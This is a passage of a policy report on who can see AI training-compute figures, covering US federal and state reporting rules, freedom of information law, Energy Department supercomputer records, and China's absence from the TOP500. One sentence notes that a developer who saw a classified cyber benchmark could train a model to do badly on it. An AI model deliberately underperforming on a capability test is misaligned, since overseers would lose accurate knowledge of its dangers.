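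Suppose a developer had decided by early April to start a run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 1 October. It would have reported the plan by 15 April, in a notice covering everything up to 15 October. If Commerce had sent questions within two weeks, the developer would have answered by the end of May, four months before the run began. After its last such run, the developer would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

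The proposal also changed the definition of a cluster. Commerce raised the minimum link speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre, so several linked buildings could count as a single cluster. It also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as in the 6ND rule.

Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. If there were only five, each would need about half a year of one employee's time, a small burden for a company that can afford a training run that large.

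With so few companies, even a combined total would be risky to publish. If four companies reported their capacity and Commerce published the sum, each could subtract its own figure and learn the combined capacity of the other three.

Commerce recognised that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act forbids publication unless the president decides that secrecy is contrary to the national defence, so only the president could have released a figure. The proposal did not require a company to justify keeping a figure secret, whereas the European Commission may require this in a case that could end in a fine.

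Commerce still had not finished the rule in mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A system that rests on an executive order is weak because the next president can end it alone, whereas removing the European duties would take new legislation. Revoking the order did not repeal the Defense Production Act, so the public has no more right to see the answers to the 2024 survey now than it had then.

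### When a freedom of information request would fail

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. One exemption protects information that another statute keeps secret, and it would probably cover the answers companies gave under the Defense Production Act. A company that volunteers a figure has to rely on Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information.

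For decades, federal appeals courts treated such information as confidential only if its release would cause "substantial competitive harm". Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Invalidates the Requirement to Show Substantial Competitive Harm* (2019) explains how the Supreme Court rejected this test in a dispute over food stamps, the government benefit for buying food. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, wanted to know how much each shop received in food stamps. The Food Marketing Institute, a trade association of grocers, joined the case to stop the release and won. Justia's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) notes that the retailers did not normally disclose the figures for individual shops, and that the government had long promised to keep them private.

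The Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) quotes the new test. Information is confidential "at least" where it meets two conditions:

- its owner customarily and actually treats it as private;
- the owner gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

The words "at least" leave open whether a company could win by meeting only the first condition. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) also quotes these words.

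Suppose OpenAI has given a federal agency the total training compute of GPT-6 Astra. The figure is commercial, since it shows roughly what the model cost to train, and OpenAI keeps it private. Its president mentioned more than 100,000 GPUs in an interview, but that revealed only part of the calculation. If the agency promised secrecy, both conditions hold and a journalist's request for the total should fail. The journalist could point out that outsiders already know the total to within a factor of two or so either way, but the Supreme Court's test does not depend on how much a rival would gain. No agency could sensibly call the chip count confidential, however, because OpenAI's president has already mentioned it publicly.

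GPT-4's compute total passes the same test just as easily, because OpenAI has never published it. Under the old test, OpenAI would have had to show that a competitor could still use a figure from 2023 to do the company serious damage, and it probably couldn't have shown that.

Harm still matters in the law. Under a 2016 amendment, agencies may withhold a record only if they reasonably foresee that its release would harm an interest the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York accepted that commercial or financial harm to the company that supplied the information was enough to meet this test. Someone requesting GPT-4's total could therefore still argue that the figure is too old to harm anyone, and would have a much better chance of succeeding than someone making the same argument about GPT-6 Astra's total.

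The Supreme Court's test also gives companies a reason not to publish compute figures. Meta could not call the chip hours for Llama 3.1 confidential, because it has published them. OpenAI can still protect figures of this kind because it has kept them private. A company that publishes one model's compute doesn't lose protection for the next, but it becomes a little harder for the company to say that it "customarily" keeps such figures private.

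### The voluntary framework of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other computer security tasks. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that developers may then ask whether an unreleased model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the government gets up to 30 days to examine the model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

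Compute figures are not known to be part of this framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes through the order task by task and mentions no compute threshold or compute report. It does say that participating companies could face more probing questions about model architecture and training data, and officials who asked about those would very likely ask about compute too.

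The rest depends on the framework, which the administration finished in early August but declined to publish, according to press reports cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Somebody filing a freedom of information request for a compute figure would therefore not know whether the government had promised the companies secrecy, which is one of the two conditions in the Supreme Court's test.

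It is reasonable to keep the benchmark classified, because a developer who saw it could train a model to do badly on it, and an attacker could learn which skills worry the government. Those reasons don't apply to the list of what companies must hand over. Biden's Commerce Department published its list of topics, invited comments, and kept only the answers secret.

Testing capabilities is arguably the better way to identify dangerous models, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* considers it a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than the 2023 order. But agencies can run a benchmark only on a model that exists, while a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts. Under the new rules, the government may first hear about a large model when the developer is nearly ready to release it, rather than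 months before training, as it would have under the 2023 rules.

The order disclaims mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that it had to, because it invokes no statute that could support a compulsory system. Even so, companies may not feel free to refuse. The government made Anthropic suspend access to its most advanced models that same month, and in October an analysis in Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system. Developers may well answer questions about compute under these conditions, even though no law requires them to.

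### What California makes public

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the public documents that the federal government never did. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, giving:

- the developer's website and a way to contact it;
- the release date;
- the languages and kinds of output the model supports;
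- its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and publish a framework explaining their general approach to managing such risks. The required disclosures do not include training compute, chips, energy or the allocation of compute.

SB 53 depends on training compute. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A model pretrained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cross that threshold with 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, but not with 1 × 10²⁵. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, even from a published report, because companies put out similar documents for smaller models. According to Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in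 2026 were below 10²⁶, so the duty to publish a report did not apply to them. People learned this from social media in December, eleven months after the law took effect.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model. It must consider, among other things, whether people other than the developer can verify that a model falls under the law. A threshold in FLOP is hard for outsiders to verify as long as developers keep their FLOP figures secret.

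California's SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. METR had to agree similar terms with Anthropic before it could tell readers about redactions, whereas SB 53 requires the developer itself to explain them.

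Normally every three months, large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The California Public Records Act does not apply to these submissions, so journalists can't obtain them. The law doesn't require compute figures in these submissions either, although a company might include one to explain why an internal model is more dangerous than the last.

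### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as closer to California's law than the original. The transparency report has the same contents as California's, which do not include compute, and the rule on redactions is almost word for word the same.

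New York's original bill would have let the attorney general read the unredacted version of a developer's safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The final text has no such provision.

One provision of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* could matter more for compute. It allows the new office that will run the law, within the Department of Financial Services, to consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could use this to propose that every transparency report give training compute, perhaps rounded to the nearest power of ten. A developer might object in court that the Act's examples, such as information after a safety incident, point to more modest additions. Still, New York could try this without passing a new law,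 while California would seemingly need one.

Illinois's law, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first in any state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Advocates had wanted audits in California and New York too, but the proposal failed in both states (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

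| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Training compute in the public report | No | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outsider with a right to read unredacted documents | None | None | The auditor |
| Highest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
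| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Anthropic spent about $1 million every 13 minutes on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The fines alone are too small to deter a large developer, though a public lawsuit might.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor checks each year whether a developer has complied with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and redactions. The act gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for this, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. That access should include training compute, because the auditor can hardly confirm that the developer has published a report for every frontier model without knowing which of its models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The audit does not cover how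 the developer divides its compute between safety and other research, because the act imposes no duty connected with that division.

The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and may limit copying and note-taking. An auditor could still check a single FLOP total under these restrictions, but it would be nearly impossible to check two weeks of job logs, as the AI Futures Project's proposal for compute reports requires.

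Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the audit's result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

### Redacting one figure

Because the state laws don't ask for compute, a figure would have to get into a filing some other way. The likeliest place is the safety framework, in which a large developer has to explain how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Suppose a developer has trained a model with 6.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and its internal framework contains this rule:

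> We repeat our risk tests after every additional 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training, a fifth of the compute used to train the original model.

Anyone who read this could multiply 1.2 × 10²⁶ by five and get the model's training compute. The developer would rather they didn't, so it publishes the following:

> We repeat our risk tests after every additional [redacted] of training, a fifth of the compute used to train the original model. *Removed: one amount of compute. Reason: trade secret. Together with the fraction, it would reveal the model's total training compute, which competitors could use to estimate our efficiency.*

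This is a good redaction. Readers still learn that the developer tests again whenever training compute grows by 20 percent, which they need to know to judge the safety rule, and the note gives a specific reason. Removing the whole sentence would hide the rule without protecting the total any better. A note that said only "confidential business information" would be weaker, because the permitted ground is a trade secret, and the developer would have to be able to show that the figure has value because rivals don't know it. That is easy to show for a model released last month and would be difficult four years later, but none of the three laws makes a developer restore a passage once the reason for removing it has gone.

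A reader who thought the redaction unjustified could do little about it. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine, presumably by arguing that the developer has failed to publish a compliant document. The attorney general would have to argue this without seeing the missing number until investigators obtained it. A freedom of information request would not help, because the developer keeps the full text and the state has no copy to release.

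A safety employee of the developer is better placed, at least in California and Illinois, where the law protects staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general with reasonable cause. New York's act contains no such protection. For example, an employee who knew that the developer had already given the figure to investors without asking them to keep it private could point out that it was no longer secret.

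From 2028 the Illinois auditor could object too. The auditor checks the section of the act that contains the rule on redactions, so a plainly unnecessary redaction might count as a material deviation, which the auditor must describe in the audit report. The developer publishes that report within 30 days and may redact it first. The developer could remove the FLOP figure again, but would struggle to claim that the auditor's criticism was a trade secret.

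Illinois officials get only the redacted audit report, even if they ask for more. The act gives them no right to an unredacted copy, but it exempts any copies they hold from freedom of information requests, so legislators apparently expected them to obtain some. Europe's regulator can demand the training compute figure, though the public can't, whereas in Illinois an auditor hired by the developer may see it without the regulator seeing it.

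## US Energy Department laboratories: public awards and classified machines

The US government's three fastest supercomputers, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, belong to the Energy Department and rank second, third and fourth in the world, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Frontier and Aurora are for open science, and the department publishes who gets time on them, how many hours they get and for what purpose. El Capitan is for nuclear weapons work, and the department publishes its speed but very little about what it does.

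### The INCITE awards

The INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) programme awards 60 percent of the available time on three supercomputers: Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and Aurora and the smaller Polaris, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. It counts time in node-hours. A node is one of the many linked computers in a supercomputer, and a node-hour is one node working for an hour.

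Researchers anywhere in the world can apply for computing time. Panels of scientists judge the proposals, and laboratory staff check that the software is ready for the machine. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs Frontier, announced that researchers submitted 143 proposals for 2026, requesting more than 141 million node-hours in total, and that 75 projects received time (OLCF 2026).

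INCITE (2026) summarizes each project and lists the researchers, their employers, the machine and the hours. AuroraGPT, a project led by Rick Stevens at Argonne to build language models for science, received 3 million node-hours on Aurora and 75,000 on Polaris. The year before, it received 770,000 on Aurora and 150,000 on Polaris, according to INCITE (2025). According to the project summary, the team will build models with 8 billion to 400 billion parameters, or more.

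Outsiders can roughly estimate how much training compute the Aurora award provides. The machine has 63,744 GPUs, according to insideHPC's *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers* (2025), with six in each node. The award therefore comes to 18 million GPU-hours, or the whole machine for about 12 days. Each of these Intel GPUs has a peak of about 840 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the team used them as efficiently as Meta used its H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, the award would provide about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is half of what Meta used for that model and close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

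The US Energy Department published the upper limit on AuroraGPT's computing hours before the team had used them, so anyone can see that AuroraGPT will not catch up with the leading models of 2026. The European Commission, by contrast, receives companies' estimates for planned training runs in confidence.

Publishing the awards does the researchers little harm. Taxpayers fund the machines, the teams mostly intend to publish their results, and few have trade secrets to protect. The public awards even include some research with military uses. INCITE lists 315,000 node-hours on Aurora for a project on shock waves over hypersonic aircraft. The project will eventually simulate a design called the High-Speed Army Reference Vehicle.

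### What actual use would add

An award is a poor guide to how much compute a project uses. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *2024 Operational Assessment Report* compares the two. Of the 17 INCITE projects on the facility's Polaris supercomputer that year, six used at least 85 percent of their hours, including three that used more than they were originally awarded. Ten used between 32 and 73 percent, and one used 18 percent.

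The facility can take back hours in the fifth and ninth months of the year from projects that are using them slowly, and it can let heavy users go up to 125 percent of their award. In 2024 it also gave some projects a total of 900,000 extra node-hours. INCITE's total use therefore slightly exceeded its target of 2.5 million node-hours, even though most projects had used less than three-quarters of their awards.

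If AuroraGPT used between 18 and 125 percent of its Aurora award, its total would be between 540,000 and 3.75 million node-hours, a sevenfold range. Even an exact total would not show how many runs failed.

Unused time is more common in a sister programme, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge. This programme gets 10 to 30 percent of the time on each machine, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). Its projects used 46 percent of their Polaris hours in 2024. Argonne's report attributes the unused time to changed priorities, software that was not ready and the distraction of other computers. A company might find such reasons embarrassing to publish, even though they are ordinary.

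The report's charts leave out the projects' names. Argonne also publishes records of individual jobs, which go back to 2008 for older machines. A file from ALCF (2026) covers Aurora from 1 January to 16 July 2026. According to ALCF's description, each record gives a job's start and end times, the number of nodes and the award programme. Numbers replace the names of the user and the project, but each project keeps the same number throughout.

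Those numbers probably don't hide a big project very well. Anyone can add up the node-hours under each one, and if an INCITE project had passed 2 million on Aurora by July, AuroraGPT would be a natural guess. Research papers can also help identify a project. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes training language models on up to 12,288 of Aurora's GPU tiles, which is 1,024 nodes, and a reader could search the records for jobs of that size.

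For open science this hardly matters. A weapons laboratory has much more reason to worry about it.

### El Capitan

Scientists at the weapons laboratories can also win INCITE time. For 2026, a team led by Tim Frolov at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California received 500,000 node-hours on Frontier to study tungsten for fusion reactors. Livermore does not publish a similar list of awards for its own machine, El Capitan.

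The El Capitan supercomputer cost $600 million. It does classified work on the US nuclear stockpile and runs "other unspecified simulations", while a smaller sibling, Tuolumne, handles unclassified work, according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025). The stockpile simulations help the United States maintain its warheads without test explosions.

In November 2024 El Capitan debuted in first place on the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers by their speed on a standard problem. ITPro's *El Capitan powers up, becomes fastest supercomputer in the world* gives its speed as 1.742 exaflops, or 1.742 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. It was still on an unclassified network then. A month later, Livermore officials told reporters that it would move to the classified network in mid-March (Salem 2024, *Wrap up*).

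The move went ahead on time. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary*, a report from the laboratory (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025), charts how many jobs of each size ran on the machine from 1 January to 16 March 2025. Livermore had made the same move with an earlier machine, Sequoia, which Johnston (2013) reports was then working only for the nuclear weapons programme after a period of open science.

Livermore kept publishing El Capitan's capacity after the move. The TOP500 of November 2025 listed a higher speed, 1.809 exaflops. HPE, which built the machine with chips from AMD, gives the same figure in *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*. The laboratory's *Livermore Computing Systems Summary* lists El Capitan's 11,039,616 cores and theoretical peak of 2.75 exaflops, and reports that 88.1 percent of the laboratory's peak computing power is on the classified network. In June 2026 Livermore also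 published the size of a new cluster for stockpile work, 952 nodes, according to Nextgov's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026).

The core count of El Capitan, the country's main weapons supercomputer, is enough to compare it with a company's AI chips. Livermore counts 252 cores in each of the machine's AMD chips, so it has about 43,800 chips. Each is roughly as fast as an H100 for AI work. El Capitan therefore has about 2.5 percent of the AI compute that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

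At 40 percent utilisation, El Capitan could perform 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold for frontier models, in about 67 days. Outsiders can't rule out that Livermore has secretly trained a model above that threshold, though this seems unlikely because it would mean giving up more than two months of weapons simulations.

### Why the speed is public and the jobs are not

In the TOP500 test, a machine solves a huge set of linear equations unrelated to weapons, so the result shows only how fast the machine is. Much of El Capitan's capacity would have become public anyway, because Congress approved the money and the suppliers wanted to advertise. The government may also want rivals to know how fast it is, since a fast machine makes it more believable that American warheads work without nuclear tests.

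Job sizes would reveal more. LeGendre and Bertsch report that an unclassified simulation with the program Ares divided its subject into 97.5 billion zones and ran on 2,048 nodes, or about 48 million zones per node. An adversary that saw a classified job on 8,192 nodes could guess that the simulation had up to 390 billion zones, enough to show details about 1.6 times finer in each direction. The guess would be crude, because other programs need different amounts of memory per zone, but it would give some idea of how finely American scientists can simulate a warhead.

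An adversary could also learn from the timing of jobs. The heads of the weapons laboratories assess the stockpile every year, so a rush of large jobs before the assessment would be expected. A hundred similar jobs at another time of year might mean somebody had found a fault in a warhead or was testing a change to its design. If the records used Argonne's system of project numbers, the adversary could see how long the work lasted and whether it started again after, say, a missile test.

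The laboratory has good reason to keep the detailed log secret, because it can't know what other evidence an adversary could combine with the records. This is true even though the record of one job would reveal almost nothing and an adversary would misread many of them. But the same argument could be made against publishing nearly any figure, and it is weak for broad totals. If Livermore published the share of El Capitan's time that went to training AI models each year, it would be hard to learn anything about a warhead from that figure, but readers could tell whether the laboratory had trained a very large model.

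The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody creates it, unless officials release it. The rule plainly covers the input to a warhead simulation, but it is less clear whether it covers a bare list of node counts. The department's classification officials decide such cases.

### Who can read the classified account

Regular users of El Capitan get time through the Advanced Technology Computing Campaign, which LeGendre and Bertsch mention briefly, so there is presumably a classified counterpart to the INCITE list. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, can read that list because it pays for the machine. Staff from Livermore and the two other weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, review each other's computing projects, but all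 three laboratories work for the same programme.

Congress provides a more independent check. Its armed services committees oversee the weapons programme and its appropriations committees fund it. Members can receive classified information by virtue of their office, but their staff need security clearances. The department's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, have cleared auditors who can examine records at the laboratories. All of these people also need a work-related reason to see a particular record.

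Government overseers are in a stronger position than METR was at Anthropic, because Livermore can't cancel an inspector's audit halfway through. But an auditor with a right to see the job log may never ask for it, and audits of large computers tend to concentrate on cost, delays and security. A senator who learned that El Capitan was spending a third of its time on something unexpected could raise it in a closed hearing but could not tell voters. The inspector general and the Government Accountability Office can publish unclassified versions of their reports, which are useful for learning about a budget overrun but would probably leave out how the machine was used.

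A company mostly chooses what to keep secret. OpenAI's president could mention 100,000 GPUs in an interview because the company was free to reveal the number. A Livermore manager who told a reporter the size of a classified job could lose their clearance and face prosecution. Trade secret law protects a company from theft and broken promises of confidentiality, but not from an analyst who works out a figure from satellite images. That protection also ends once the figure is generally known, whereas classified information normally stays classified after a leak.

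Classification has one advantage for the public over corporate secrecy, because Executive Order 13526, from 2009, forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency or to prevent embarrassment. An AI company may keep its compute secret to hide inefficiency or prevent embarrassment, unless a law or contract requires disclosure. However, only people with clearances can tell when an official has violated the order.

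### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico opened a supercomputer called Venado in April 2024 and used it for open science for about a year. The plan "has always been to move it to the secure network", a laboratory official says in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025). In January 2025, before the move, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to put one of OpenAI's reasoning models on it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). OpenAI said that researchers at all three weapons laboratories would share it. By August, OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado inside the classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

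Venado has 2,560 Nvidia GPUs, each roughly equal to an H100. Even if o3 ran on all of them day and night, it would use about 22 million GPU-hours a year, or 0.15 percent of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. This is too little compute to matter to OpenAI's competitors.

Each side could learn more sensitive information about the other. By measuring the operations per token, a Los Alamos engineer could estimate o3's number of active parameters, which OpenAI has not published. An OpenAI engineer could tell from the token counts when weapons scientists were using the model and how heavily.

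Anyone seeking figures for the compute that o3 uses on Venado would therefore face both commercial secrecy and classification. The laboratory's use of the model would remain classified even if OpenAI gave up its commercial secrets. If the government declassified that use, OpenAI could still object that the figures would expose o3's design, and the objection would probably succeed under federal freedom of information law. Either party can also cite the other's secrets when it refuses to release figures, even if its own reason is weak.

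### The Genesis Mission and shared machines

These arrangements are becoming more common. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order to combine the department's supercomputers and scientific data with companies' AI models. ALCF says the mission aims for breakthroughs in scientific discovery, energy innovation and national security, so it covers both open and classified research. The order gave the department 90 days to identify the computing resources available, including those of industry partners. It also called for policies to protect trade secrets, but did not require the department to publish what it identified.

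Companies are also helping to pay for new laboratory machines. Roach (2026) reports in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* that Lux, the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the department, entered the ranking at number 14. When they announced the deal in October 2025, an official told Reuters that the companies would provide the machines and the capital, the department would house them, and both sides would share the computing power. The same week, Nvidia and Oracle announced Solstice, a still larger machine for Argonne.

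| Arrangement | Terms and figures disclosed | Not known to be public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 on Venado | The model, the machine and the three laboratories | Price, hours and tokens used |
| AMD's Lux and its successor | $1 billion for two machines; the kind of chip in Lux; its speed | Each side's share of the compute |
| Nvidia and Oracle's Solstice | 100,000 Blackwell GPUs planned | Each side's share of the compute |
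| Genesis Mission agreements | Names of 24 partner organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Compute that each partner contributes |

The capacity of these machines is public, as El Capitan's is. Solstice would have about as many GPUs as OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra, and its builders announced the number in advance. The companies' shares of the machines are unpublished and matter more, because a company that received half of a 100,000-GPU machine in return for its investment would get a valuable benefit from a public laboratory.

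The department already has a way to publish companies' use of its computers. Type One Energy, a private fusion company, received 1.1 million node-hours on Frontier through INCITE for 2026, and OLCF announced the figure, the company's name and the purpose of the research. If a company gets its hours through a partnership agreement instead, the same kind of work on the same kind of machine can be a trade secret. The department could require partners to publish at least their total hours on each machine, which would reveal no more about a company's methods than an INCITE award does.

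## China's exascale computers and the TOP500 list

Entry to the TOP500 ranking is voluntary, and Livermore chooses to publish El Capitan's speed. From 2019 until June 2026, Chinese supercomputing centres kept their fastest machines off the list. At least two of those machines reportedly reached exascale, meaning 10¹⁸ operations a second, before any American computer did. Outsiders learned a good deal about them because the scientists who used them kept publishing papers.

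### How the ranking works

The organisers have published a new list every June and November since 1993. To enter, a computer's operator runs a test called Linpack and submits the result through the project's website, according to South China Morning Post's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500*. Solving the test's n linear equations takes about ⅔n³ operations, so:

speed ≈ ⅔n³ ÷ time taken

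Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee, introduced the test and co-founded the list. LineShine, in Shenzhen, China, is now in first place. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives n for LineShine's run as 37,647,359, which makes about 3.6 × 10²² operations. At LineShine's score of 2.198 exaflops, the run took about four and a half hours. Apart from tuning the software, taking part requires very little of an operator.

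Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, which are more precise than AI training needs, so its scores can't be compared directly with the 16-bit speeds of AI chips. A machine's Linpack score is also lower than its theoretical peak. LineShine reached about 80 percent of its peak, and El Capitan 66 percent.

### How China's leading machines left the list

China first took the top spot in 2010. Sunway TaihuLight, at the national supercomputing centre in Wuxi, held it for two years from 2016 with a score of 93 petaflops, or 0.093 exaflops. Two American machines had overtaken it by November 2018, but China was still close to the United States overall. Chinese machines accounted for 31.9 percent of the list's total speed, and American machines for 37.8 percent (TOP500, 2019).

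The withholding had begun by then. Data Center Dynamics repeats a report that two Chinese machines, with scores of about 260 and 315 petaflops, were provisionally submitted in 2019 and withdrawn before publication. Either would have easily beaten the leader, America's Summit, which scored 148.6 petaflops. In June 2019, South China Morning Post's *China ‘has decided not to fan the flames on supercomputing rivalry’* cited unnamed people who said Chinese decision makers had held back new machines made by Sugon to avoid worsening trade tensions.

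Despite the restraint, the US government restricted sales the same month to Sugon, three of its affiliates and an institute in Wuxi that the Chinese military owns, MIT Technology Review reported. American officials were worried about computers that could help develop nuclear weapons and other military equipment.

In March 2021, two Chinese machines reportedly passed one exaflop on Linpack: Sunway OceanLight, TaihuLight's successor in Wuxi, and Tianhe-3, from another line of Chinese supercomputers. In April the US government added seven Chinese supercomputing organisations to its Entity List of bodies that American exporters need a licence to supply. They included the Wuxi and Shenzhen centres and Phytium, which designed processors for Tianhe-3, according to the Federal Register. The two test results became public only in October, when The Next Platform, a trade publication, reported them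 from unnamed sources. Neither machine appeared on the TOP500 list that November, or has since.

Smaller Chinese systems stayed on the list, and in mid-2022 China still had 173 systems there, more than the 126 in the United States. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) dates the end of Chinese submissions to 2023, probably because China kept submitting smaller machines after it had stopped submitting its leading ones.

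Old machines eventually become too slow for the list, so a country's total falls if it doesn't replace them. China had 30 systems in June 2026, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026), and 18 in November, according to Xinhua. Only 27 machines dropped off between those two lists. At least 13 of them must have been Chinese, since China's total fell by 12 even though it had added a new machine.

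### Documented and inferred reasons

China is not known to have published an order to stop submitting to the TOP500, so the best evidence comes from people close to the work. In 2022 an anonymous Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post that research institutions had "indefinitely halted" their reports to the list because of trade frictions with the United States. The year before, a contact at a Chinese facility had complained to The Next Platform that so much engineering work would get no global recognition.

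These two anonymous accounts suggest that the researchers did not themselves choose to stay silent and that the trade dispute was at least part of the reason. Zhou Yu, a geographer at Vassar College, was more cautious in 2022 because some Chinese universities were still submitting data. A ban that covered only the most important machines would explain both the silence and the continued submissions.

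Officials' aims can only be inferred. Dongarra speculated in 2023 that if China had the world's fastest computer, the United States might restrict technology further, as Ling reports in *US guru says China’s supercomputer power may exceed all countries*. This agrees with the anonymous accounts from 2019. It also makes sense because China depended on foreign factories to make advanced chips, and a headline about a Chinese exascale machine would have drawn attention to whoever made its processors.

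The Next Platform suggested that China might not have wanted to take first place only to lose it within months. Observers expected the American machine Frontier to join the list in November 2021 with a higher score. Frontier arrived late, in mid-2022, and scored 1.1 exaflops, less than the 1.3 by then reported for Tianhe-3. Chinese officials could not have known that in early 2021, but fear of losing to Frontier doesn't explain why they had withheld machines in 2019 or why they kept these two off the list afterwards.

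The same article mentions a theory that China left the ranking to make it worthless. China's return in 2026 counts against that theory.

### What papers and prize entries gave away

The Chinese teams entered both machines for the Gordon Bell Prize, one of the highest awards in supercomputing, given for scientific programs that run well on large computers. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021) won it that year with a simulation on the new Sunway. The simulation took 304 seconds to perform a task that Google had said would take an ordinary supercomputer 10,000 years. The team reported a speed of 4.4 exaflops, at a lower numerical precision than Linpack uses.

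Papers also describe the hardware they ran on. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) gives the new Sunway 102,400 nodes, each with a peak of 13.824 trillion 64-bit operations a second:

102,400 × (13.824 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.42 × 10¹⁸

The theoretical peak is therefore about 1.42 exaflops, a little above the 1.3 that sources had leaked. The leaked Linpack score of 1.05 exaflops would be 74 percent of that peak, the same percentage as TaihuLight's official score. The match may be partly luck, but it is a good reason to believe the leak.

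The figures for Tianhe-3 are harder to check. The first report put its peak at about 1.3 exaflops, the same figure it gave for the Sunway. At a conference in November 2021, David Kahaner of the Asian Technology Information Program gave a peak of 1.7 exaflops and a score of 1.3. Data Center Dynamics attributes the difference between the reports to the machine being incomplete when it was first tested.

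Details of LineShine leaked in the same way before its official debut. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), which appeared in April, gave the number of nodes and the speed of their processors. Anyone could use these figures to calculate a peak of 2.47 exaflops. At 80 percent efficiency, the machine would score about 2.0 exaflops, enough to beat El Capitan's 1.809. LineShine entered the list two months later.

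| Machine | On the list? | Linpack score, exaflops | Basis for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunway OceanLight | No | 1.05 | Unnamed sources, supported by papers |
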